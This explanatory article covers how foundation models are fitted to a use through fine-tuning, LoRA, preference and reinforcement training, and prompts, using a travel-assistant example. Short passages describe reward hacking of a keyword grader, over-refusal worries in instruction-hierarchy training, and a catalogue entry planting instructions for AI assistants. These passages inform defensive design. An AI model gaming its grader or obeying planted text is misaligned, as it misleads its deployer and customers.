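# Fitting a General AI Model to a Particular Use: Fine-Tuning and Specific Instructions

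## What it means to fit a general model to one use

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can put to many uses. The same model may summarise contracts for a law firm and answer customers for a shop. People fit it to one of those jobs mainly by training it further or by telling it more exactly what the job requires. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, chose the name to stress that such a model is unfinished. Others build on it and inherit its flaws along with its abilities.

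### What pretraining produces and what later training adds

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting well across all kinds of documents takes a good deal of factual knowledge and some reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", which a model needs the procedure for multiplying multi-digit numbers to continue.

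A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. If a customer types a question about Lisbon in October, the most likely continuation may be an answer, or it may be three more questions like those on a travel forum. Users can steer the model toward an answer by formatting the input as a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of this method that placed fourteen sample conversations before the real request.

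Post-training, the next stage, trains the model to normally give helpful answers. Developers train it on requests paired with good answers, and then on comparisons or scores that make better answers more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics and code, and then on long documents. For the version meant for everyday chat, the team used 2,152,112 prompts with example answers, 259,922 prompts with a better and a worse answer, and a last round of reinforcement learning. For one of the larger models, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took nine.

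Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill is new. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares two models before and after post-training on a benchmark of software repairs. Before post-training, one model already edited and tested code in a large share of its attempts, while the other often got stuck exploring the files. The post-trained versions more reliably completed the full cycle of editing, testing, recovering from errors and submitting. However, the versions before and after post-training ran under different supporting software, so training may not account for the whole difference. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that any training method may either make existing behaviour more likely or extend what the model can do, so the method's name does not show which has happened. According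 to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), post-training has little to build on where a basic skill is missing altogether.

Many papers use "base model" only for a model that has just been pretrained. In the wider sense, the term means whatever model an adaptation starts from. For most companies, that model already follows instructions.

Such a model still lacks information about any particular deployer, the company or person who puts it to work. Ettinger and colleagues aimed their chat model at "typical user needs", which included short answers and the ability to call outside software. OpenAI takes a comparable approach in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that deployers and users can override, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave the default conversational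 style as warm, empathetic and helpful. A default is a guess about what most people want. One travel company may want a brisk list of options and another a long chat, and general training cannot satisfy both unless somebody specifies what each company wants.

### A travel company's assistant

Suppose a travel company wants an assistant on its website that helps customers plan trips. The company's needs can be broken down into requirements, each a single checkable thing that the output should do or avoid. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 requirements for this kind of assistant from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors. Six of the eight requirements in the table follow their list; the day-by-day layout and the catalogue rule are additions.

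| Requirement | Kind | Would a general model probably meet it unasked? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only sites within the area the customer named | Content | Yes, nearly always |
| Lay out a trip of several days day by day | Format | Yes |
| Keep a friendly, casual and enthusiastic tone | Style | Friendly, yes; casual, less surely |
| Do not handle bookings or payments | Content | Unsure; it may offer to |
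| Ask about budget, interests and diet if the customer gave none | Conditional | Often not |
| Mention visa and entry rules, for foreign trips only | Conditional | Sometimes |
| Warn of weather that could spoil an activity on the planned dates | Conditional | Sometimes |
| Recommend only hotels and tours in the company's current catalogue | Content | No |

The estimates in the last column rest partly on Yang and colleagues' measurements of three models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a model as guessing a requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met the requirement when the prompt didn't mention it. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, 39.9% of content requirements, 32.0% of style requirements and 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only to some requests. These are averages over several tasks, and the figures for the travel items could differ. Newer models probably meet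 more of the listed requirements without being told. But even the most capable model can't use the catalogue until someone provides it, because the document is private and changes every week.

Yang and colleagues call the omission of such requirements underspecification. An underspecified prompt leaves out something essential, so several conflicting behaviours all fit it. The prompt in their travel example covers the task, the tone and the ban on bookings, but not visas or weather. If the adviser then doesn't mention visas, a customer may not learn that they need one until they reach the border. The prompt's writer need not have been careless. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews findings from linguistics that people leave things unsaid in most of what they say to each other. A human travel agent fills the gaps from experience of the job and of the employer.

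### Ways to close the gap

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers, and the system prompt is the part that the deployer writes once and places before every conversation. The company has five main ways to bring its requirements to bear:

- It can write instructions, stating in the system prompt that foreign trips need a note on visas.
- It can put examples in the prompt, a few conversations that show the wanted tone and layout.
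- It can set up retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents, such as today's catalogue entries for Lisbon, and places them in the prompt.
- It can fine-tune the model, training it further on data or rewards chosen for the purpose, such as several thousand chats that its best agents handled.
- It can continue the pretraining, giving the model further practice in next-word prediction on a large body of travel text.

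Only the last two of the five change the model's weights. Continued pretraining usually takes far more text than fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a closely related stage, smaller than pretraining and larger than fine-tuning, in which developers mix specialised material with general text. A company can combine all five, and retrieval is especially easy to combine with the others.

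### What counts as better output

Output quality for a given use is how well a model's outputs meet that use's requirements across the requests people actually send. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers rely on four substitutes.

The oldest measure is accuracy on labelled questions. The company could collect 500 questions about entry rules, record the right answers and count how many the assistant gets right. The result is easy to reproduce and to compare between models, but it covers only questions with one right answer, and most requests don't have one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the requests customers had sent to OpenAI's models and found that 45.6% asked for new text and 3.5% asked for a classification. They also trained models on two public collections of standard language tasks. Human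 judges preferred the outputs of those models to a common baseline less than 30% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on human feedback. Test questions may also have been in the training data, in which case a high score reflects memory.

A second measure is the share of requirements met. Yang and colleagues used an automatic checker for each requirement, either a short program or another language model, and a human reviewer agreed with the results 95.6% of the time. This measure comes closest to what a deployer wants to know, but it needs careful scoring. Their checkers count a conditional requirement as met whenever it does not apply. If 20 customers in 100 ask about foreign trips, an assistant that never mentions visas would score 80% on the visa rule. A plain average across requirements also gives a missing visa note the same weight as a missing heading.

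The larger weakness is that nobody can check a requirement that nobody has thought of. Yang and colleagues work out how many outputs a developer must read to notice one. Let p be the chance that a given output reveals the problem, which is the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the model violates it, times the chance that the reader notices. To find the problem with probability s, the developer must read N outputs:

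N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

If a fifth of the requests concern foreign trips, the assistant omits the visa note in half of those, and the reader notices every omission, then p is 0.1 and the reader must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding an omission. If the assistant omits the note in only a tenth of the foreign-trip requests, the reader must read 149. Few developers read that many outputs after every change to a prompt.

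A judge can pick the better of two answers to the same request without a list of criteria, so tone and usefulness can count even when no one can define them. The outcome depends on who judges. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and acknowledge that their models reflect the preferences of that group and of the researchers, rather than human values at large. Judges can also reward the wrong thing. Ettinger and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and they limited the difference in length between paired answers in the chat part of their preference data to 100 tokens. A judge may well prefer a long, charming itinerary to a shorter one that includes the visa note, especially if the judge does not know that the trip needs a visa.

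The same change can raise some of these measures and lower others. In the last round of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo chat model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 93.4%, and the score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 36.3 to 39.7. The score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare pairs of answers, fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Whether that round improved the model depends on the job, and a travel company might reasonably have preferred the earlier version.

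The fourth measure is results in the field, such as completed bookings, complaints, calls passed on to staff, and customers turned away at the airport. These results can reveal consequences that no test designer foresaw. They are also slow and noisy, and a company that changes its prompt and its prices in the same month will struggle to tell which change affected bookings. Some harms never appear in the company's records because the customer goes elsewhere. Laboratory results do not fill this gap by themselves. Yang and colleagues did not study working developers, and they caution that the patterns they found may not carry over to practice.

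### A short history of training and telling

In 2018 the usual way to fit a language model to a task was to train it for that task. OpenAI's first GPT model, released that June with 117 million parameters (weights), was given general pretraining and then fine-tuned separately for each task, with labelled examples and only small changes to its design. ULMFiT and BERT, two other language models of that period, were adapted in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues place the turning point around BERT, describing this kind of pretraining as one speciality within language research before 2019 and the basis for most of the field's work afterwards. Someone who wanted to sort reviews and also answer questions still needed labelled data for both, and usually ended up with two fine-tuned models.

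GPT-3 changed this in 2020 because people could adapt it by writing a description of the task or a few examples into the prompt. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Researchers call this way of adapting a model in-context learning, since the model picks up the task from the prompt with no change to its weights. Bommasani and colleagues stress that nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do this or expected that it would. The results were passable on many tasks but often depended on careful wording.

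In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions, using human demonstrations and rankings. They argued that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred the trained one 71% of the time, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The training also made instructions far more useful, because a deployer could now write a plain one and expect the model to follow it most of the time.

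In 2018 a company with a special use had little alternative to training a model. Since 2022 it has been able to start from a model that follows instructions and choose between writing down what it wants and training the model on examples. An instruction takes a few minutes to write and is easy to withdraw. Fine-tuning needs data and testing, and the company may have to repeat the work when it moves to a newer base model, so fine-tuning is worth the extra effort only if it produces output that a better prompt would not have produced.

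## How further training and instructions each change the output

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to draw the next one. The probability of a given answer therefore depends on the prompt and the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while an instruction changes the prompt. Either can make a travel assistant more likely to mention visas, but they need different materials and upkeep.

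### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a file of example conversations. Chat models use a particular format, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes as a list of messages, each with some content and a role, such as developer, user or assistant. For the travel company, one example might contain the standing instructions, a customer's question about a fortnight in Vietnam, and an experienced agent's reply. The training software usually counts errors only in the reply, because that is the part the model will write.

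The software runs the model over the conversation and notes the probability that the model gave to each token of the reply, given everything before that token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; w)

A token's loss is zero if the model was certain of it, and grows as the probability falls. Suppose the agent's reply turns to entry rules and the model gave the word "visa" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.00. If training raises the probability to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.92. If the three tokens around it have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 both before and after training, the total loss for the four tokens falls from 3.38 to 1.30, and the chance that the model writes exactly those four tokens rises from about 3% to 27%.

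To lower the loss, the software computes its slope with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill:

new w = w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. One step barely changes the probability of "visa", and moving it from 0.05 to 0.40 may take many such examples. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which sells training as a service, reduces the cycle to four commands: generate tokens, compute the slopes, update the weights and save the result.

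Fine-tuning pushes the model harder toward tokens it had given a low probability. The model computes probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the slope of the loss with respect to the target token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. The upward push on that score is therefore 0.95 when p is 0.05, 0.60 when p is 0.40, and almost nothing when p is 0.99, so training on replies the model would have written anyway changes it very little.

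Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model the faults in its examples. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the agents mentioned visas in only half of their chats about foreign trips, a model that fits those chats perfectly will mention visas half the time. The loss also gives every token equal weight, so getting the length of a permitted stay wrong may not raise it any more than failing to predict an unusual adjective. A company that wants the visa note every time has to correct the old chats before training on them.

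### Training a small added set of weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It requires storing several extra numbers for each weight during training, so it usually needs about ten times as much hardware as running the model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this overhead by freezing the original weights and training a small set of new ones alongside them.

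Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In practice a fixed constant multiplies BA. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A. For a W of 4096 by 4096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4096 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 4096, which makes 131,072 in all, or 0.8% of the full count. B starts out filled with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The price of the saving is that BA can change W only in 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts.

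Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this restriction matters by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates in every setting. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Low-rank adapters (the added matrices) matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened.

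The team explains this by how much information an adapter can store. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and ordinary text carries roughly 1 bit per token for a language model. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million and could hold about 96 million bits. If the travel company has 5,000 chats with 500 tokens of replies in each, the replies total 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 2.5 million bits, which is well within that limit. The estimate is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data.

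LoRA did worse when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help. It also did worse when the team followed many earlier users and added it only to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a developer who switches methods and keeps the old setting could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

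LoRA reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of trained weights. For an N by N weight matrix W, a full training pass takes 3N² multiplications: N² to run the model, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out the change to W. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own two small matrices, which are N by r and r by N. At N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full training.

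Thinking Machines Lab sells training that relies on LoRA, so outside checks are valuable. In mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, which used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, LoRA again matched full fine-tuning when data were scarce. The hosting company Baseten (2025) found the same on a task of writing up clinical notes. LoRA at rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at that size.

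Two models with equal loss can still differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights that the two methods produce and found very different structures. Two such models could perform equally well on the training task but differ elsewhere, for instance in forgetting (losing abilities they had before fine-tuning).

### Raw text, comparisons and scores

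A company without a file of model replies can train on other material. The methods differ mainly in what the company has to supply.

| Method | What the company supplies | What training makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A large body of travel documents | Text like the documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests, each with a good reply | The good reply |
| Preference training | Requests, each with a better and a worse reply | The better reply, relative to the worse |
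| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Requests and a way to score any reply | Replies that score above the model's own average |

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but applies it to every token of a document. An 800-token guidebook page gives the model about 800 predictions to practise on, and nobody has to label anything. The model can learn place names, facts and trade vocabulary this way. But guidebooks don't contain examples of an adviser asking a customer about budget or diet, so the company will probably need to train on conversations afterwards. LoRA is less suitable for continued pretraining because, according to Thinking Machines Lab, researchers agree that it performs worse than full fine-tuning on the very large datasets typical of pretraining.

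Preference training relies on judges' choices between pairs of replies, so it suits qualities such as tone. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for GPT-3, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the judges' choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers reply a to reply b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of a − score of b)))

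If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. The developer then trains the main model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model on its own output. The model generates several replies to one request, a grader scores each, and the software subtracts the group's average from each score to get that reply's weight. If one of eight replies includes the visa note and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.125, so the successful reply gets a weight of +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. The software then adjusts the model to make replies with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

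A score carries far less information than a written reply. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training on scores provides about one bit per attempt, whereas supervised fine-tuning provides some information with every token. In one of the lab's experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights could easily store that much, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

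The grader has to be accurate, because the model will exploit any gap between the score and what the developer meant, which researchers call reward hacking. A grader that only looks for the word "visa" would also reward an assistant that warns about visas before a weekend in the customer's own country. To limit this problem in *IH-Challenge*, a training set from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that a short program could grade. They also worried that a model might learn to refuse whenever something like a password appeared, so they added harmless tasks in which a refusal counted as a failure.

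### Reward with a penalty for moving away

Training on a reward alone can take the model a long way from its starting point and damage writing that was fine before. Developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the base model. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y to some request, p(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward under p − β × D(p ‖ p₀)

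where D(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets how much a given departure costs.

The best possible p has a simple form:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between p and the solution. A divergence is never negative, so no other p scores higher than the solution.

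Suppose the base model gives a reply without the visa note 90% of the time and a reply with it 10%. The first reply has a reward of 0, the second has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The first reply's weight is then 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the second's is 0.1 × exp(1/0.5), or about 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.64, raises the second reply's probability from 10% to about 45%.

It stops there because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 45% the objective is about 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged base model. A model that always gave the note would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.15, so its objective would be lower than the base model's. How often the note appears depends heavily on β. It would appear in only 12% of replies with β at 5 and in more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

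An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reward term by p₀. Real models seldom give a possible answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. If a correct reply has a one-in-a-million chance, 320,000 attempts will probably not produce it, and the grader can't reward a reply that never appears. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that a model that earns no reward at the start of training learns nothing. Supervised fine-tuning on a written example avoids this problem because it pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

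The same formula gives a shorter way to train on preferences. Solving it for the reward shows that the difference in reward between two replies equals

β × (log [p(a) / p₀(a)] − log [p(b) / p₀(b)])

Z has cancelled out of this expression. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the expression into the formula for judges' choices and adjusts the main model until it predicts those choices well, so the developer no longer needs a separate reward model.

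Real training only approaches this ideal. Some developers also leave out the divergence penalty. For example, the objective that Thinking Machines Lab gives for its reinforcement learning experiments doesn't include one.

### Instructions as added text

An instruction doesn't change the model's weights. It adds text to the input from which the model computes its probabilities, and this changes the probabilities at every later step. Suppose an assistant mentions visas in 20% of replies about foreign trips. If the company adds a sentence to the system prompt asking for a visa note, the figure might rise to 95%. If the company deletes the sentence, the figure returns to 20% in the next conversation. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes a prompt as selecting among the behaviours that a fixed model can produce, and fine-tuning as changing that set of behaviours.

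An instruction has such a strong effect only because earlier training, like that of Ouyang and colleagues, prepared the model to follow it. Developers now also train models to handle conflicting instructions, since the same prompt may contain instructions from the company, the customer and a web page.

Guo and colleagues built such training for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. In each task, a higher-ranking message gave a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in the reply, and a lower-ranking message was designed to make the model break it. A program checked whether the reply followed the rule, and reinforcement fine-tuning used the results to train the model. The model's score rose from 83% to 95% on a separate test of conflicts between developers and users, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between OpenAI's own system messages and developers. Some other results got slightly worse.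 The model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of instructions from that of further training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks in which a tool's output conflicted with other instructions. The model got 4% right when it answered at once and 27% when it reasoned first. A note in the prompt about which source ranks higher raised this to 33%, and training on ranked instructions raised it to 39%. The training data contained no tool messages, so the model had applied what it learned from other conflicts. It still failed on most of the conflicts, though it got 84% right when the instructions agreed. Current models are far more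 capable, so these results are weak evidence of how often they fail.

### Whose instruction prevails

OpenAI publishes the ranking that it trains its models to apply. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec has five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which come only from OpenAI's published rules and which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary, for instance by the user's age.
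3. Developer instructions, from the company that builds the application.
4. User instructions, from the person in the conversation.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that give way even to a hint from context.

The text most companies call their system prompt is a developer message in this scheme, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies.

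OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. It said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. However, the rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions moved a long way down, from root to user level. OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use past conversations and other context to work out what a person wants.

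For a travel company, OpenAI's removal of most of its detailed style guidance may matter more. A deployer that relied on the published defaults for tone now has more reason to write its own. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are still defaults, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

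Guo and colleagues express the ranking as a procedure. Start with the set of all possible replies. Go through the roles from the highest to the lowest, and at each one keep only the replies that satisfy its instructions. If that would leave no replies, ignore that role's instructions and carry on with the set as it was:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply remains, otherwise Bᵢ₋₁

Here Bᵢ is the set of replies left after role i, and Cᵢ is the set that role i would accept. Suppose the company forbids bookings, and a customer asks the assistant to book a hotel and to answer in Portuguese. No reply satisfies both the company and the customer, so the formula, read strictly, discards the request for Portuguese along with the booking. OpenAI's own rules, however, apply to each instruction separately, so the assistant should decline the booking in Portuguese.

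The ranking affects how a company should write its prompt. If the prompt sets a casual tone, that instruction outranks a customer's request for a formal one, so a company that doesn't mind should say that customers may change the tone. Retrieved text ranks lowest. If a hotel's catalogue entry includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend it before all others, the model should treat the instruction as part of the description and not follow it.

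### Rules, examples, reference files and skills

A rule states a requirement, such as "For trips abroad, say whether the traveller needs a visa." Rules work well for requirements that the company can put into words, including conditional ones, and anyone reading the prompt can see what is required. They work less well for something like a house style, which is harder to put into words.

Three sample replies may convey the right degree of cheerfulness better than a paragraph of adjectives. But the model has to infer what the examples have in common, and it may pick up an accidental similarity. If all three samples describe four-day city breaks, the assistant may start to favour short city breaks.

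Reference files supply facts, such as the catalogue or the rules on refunds. The company can include a short file in every prompt and use retrieval to select passages from a long one. The assistant usually also needs a rule for how to use the file, for instance that it must recommend only hotels listed there.

Skill files hold instructions for one kind of job. Provencher describes them in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* as essentially prompts that developers store as text files. The model normally sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file when it is relevant to a request. Suppose the travel company has twelve files of 2,000 tokens each, on cruises, school trips, lost passports and so on. Putting them all into every prompt would take 24,000 tokens, while twelve descriptions of 40 tokens each and one open file would take 2,480. This depends on good descriptions.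 If the one for lost passports is vague, the model may never open the file, and its instructions will have no effect.

Provencher writes that people who have used coding agents for a year have probably accumulated a lot of bloated instructions, many of them written to correct faults that newer models no longer have.

### Cost, revision, data and a new base model

Instructions add to the cost of every call because the model has to process them each time, while the expense of fine-tuning comes at the start. Suppose the travel company's instructions take 3,000 tokens, the assistant handles 10,000 calls a day, and the provider charges $1 per million tokens of input. The instructions then cost $30 a day. If training let the company cut them to 300 tokens, it would save $27 a day, and a $5,000 training project would pay for itself in about six months. These figures are invented, and real ones could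 favour either approach. Many providers discount text that repeats from call to call, and some charge more to run a customised model, both of which reduce the savings from training. A company gains far more if training lets it replace a large model with a small, cheap one.

Prompts are much quicker to revise than weights. When a country changes its entry rules, someone can edit a sentence in the prompt and the next customer gets the new advice. Nobody can edit a single fact directly in the weights, so the company has to correct its examples, train again and test the result. This is also true with LoRA, although the company can easily return to an earlier version by swapping one small adapter for another, and one server can run many adapters on the same base model.

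A bad prompt edit can also do damage quickly. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 one unreviewed edit to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. Dingler recommends keeping a prompt in a versioned file with an owner, a named model and a set of tests. In an example about summarising support tickets, a new version must agree with a written severity scale on at least 97% of 114 test tickets before it can replace the old one. Each test costs money to run because it calls the model, and Dingler suspects that this is why many teams skip them.

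A company can write its first instructions without any data, though it needs test requests to find out whether they work, as it would for a trained model. Supervised fine-tuning also takes a set of good replies, often thousands, and reinforcement fine-tuning takes a grader that the model can't fool. Dingler points out that records of a prompted assistant's work are a natural source of training data, so a company can begin with instructions and train later if the instructions fall short.

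The two approaches differ most when the base model changes. A LoRA adapter's update, BA, corrects one particular weight matrix, W. A new model has different matrices, often of a different size, so the old BA is useless and the company has to train again. It can reuse its examples, although it should check whether the new model still needs them.

The same prompt may have a different effect on a new model. Dingler cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. In its guide to the GPT-6 models, OpenAI suggests prompts to address behaviour it observed in GPT-6 Astra, and advises developers to evaluate them with whichever model they choose. A provider may also update a model without a request from the deployer, so a company's output can change, for example by no longer including visa notes, even if the company has never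 edited its prompt.

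## Theory: what a prompt can reach and what needs new weights

Instructions are easier to change than weights, so a company would like to know in advance whether any prompt could produce the output it wants. Theorists have mostly studied this question in idealised predictors and very small networks, where they can prove what a prompt can and can't do.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of source, such as hotel reviews, contracts and recipes. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat each kind as a task, meaning a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The text carries no label for its task, so a model has to infer the task from the words so far. The best possible predictor averages over all the tasks:

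P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | task, text so far) × P(task | text so far)

By Bayes' rule, the last term is proportional to the task's frequency in pretraining multiplied by the probability of the text so far given that task. Any predictor other than this Bayesian mixture has a higher average loss on the pretraining data, by an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. With enough weights and training, a model should therefore come close to the mixture.

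On this account, a prompt works as evidence about the task. Suppose formal and casual travel advice were equally common in pretraining, and the prompt contains a phrase that is ten times as likely to come before casual advice as before formal advice. The phrase raises the probability of casual advice from 50% to 91% without changing the model's weights.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind show theoretically that if the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt can move almost all the probability onto it. The model then predicts about as well as one built for that task alone.

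They also derive two limits. A prompt may be unable to adapt the model to a mixture of several tasks, because evidence tends to favour one task over the others. It also can't supply a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture, because a task that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

### One coin and two coins

Coin tosses make this precise. Suppose a predictor has trained on tosses of many coins, each with its own chance of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ideal prediction for the next toss is then

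P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

With no tosses, this gives 0.5. If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prefix of eight tosses with one head gives the right prediction, 2/10 or 0.2. But eight tosses are weak evidence, so if the next ten real tosses include four heads, the prediction rises to 6/20, or 0.30. A prefix of 98 tosses with 19 heads also gives 0.2, and the same ten tosses move it only to 24/110, or 0.22.

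The second target is a coin from a bag that holds equal numbers of two kinds, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The right prediction starts at 0.5 and moves quickly toward 0.2 or 0.8 as the tosses come in. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, it equals

P(heads) = (0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2) / (4ᵈ + 1)

After six heads in ten tosses, d is 2 and the odds are 16 to 1 that this is the 80% coin, so the right prediction is 0.76. The predictor trained on all kinds of coins gives 7/12, or 0.58. Adding a balanced prefix of 49 heads in 98 tosses makes its prediction worse. It then starts at 0.5, as it should, but the same ten tosses move it only to 56/110, or 0.51, because the prefix counts as strong evidence for a fair coin, and there is no fair coin in the bag.

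No other prefix would do the job. After h heads and t tails, the probability that the ideal predictor gives to a coin with a chance θ of heads is proportional to

θʰ × (1 − θ)ᵗ

The logarithm of this expression, h log θ + t log(1 − θ), is a concave function of θ, so the curve can have only one peak. No values of h and t produce peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8, and a longer prefix only makes the peak narrower. Fine-tuning can succeed because it changes the rule that turns tosses into predictions. Given enough tosses from the bag, training can replace the first formula with the second.

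The proof depends on the predictor's pretraining data. A predictor trained only on these two kinds of coin would still assign probability to both after a balanced prefix. Genewein and colleagues also consider a theoretical predictor that mixes every process a computer could simulate. For any such process, some prompt will bring this predictor close to it, although the prompt may have to be extremely long. A large language model has been trained on a good deal of text about probability, so "a bag with two kinds of coin" may count as a single task for it, and a sentence describing the bag might be enough.

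### What the small networks did

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small networks, a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 tosses from random coins and then adapted them to each target with sequences of 50 tosses. They measured how far each network's predictions fell short of the best possible ones on sequences of up to 200 tosses.

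One way to adapt the networks was to put six real tosses in front of every sequence. There are only 64 such prefixes, so the team tried them all. None reached the optimum, even for the single 20% coin. This is hard because the coin formula gives 0.125 after six tosses with no heads and 0.25 after six with one head, and neither is close enough to 0.2.

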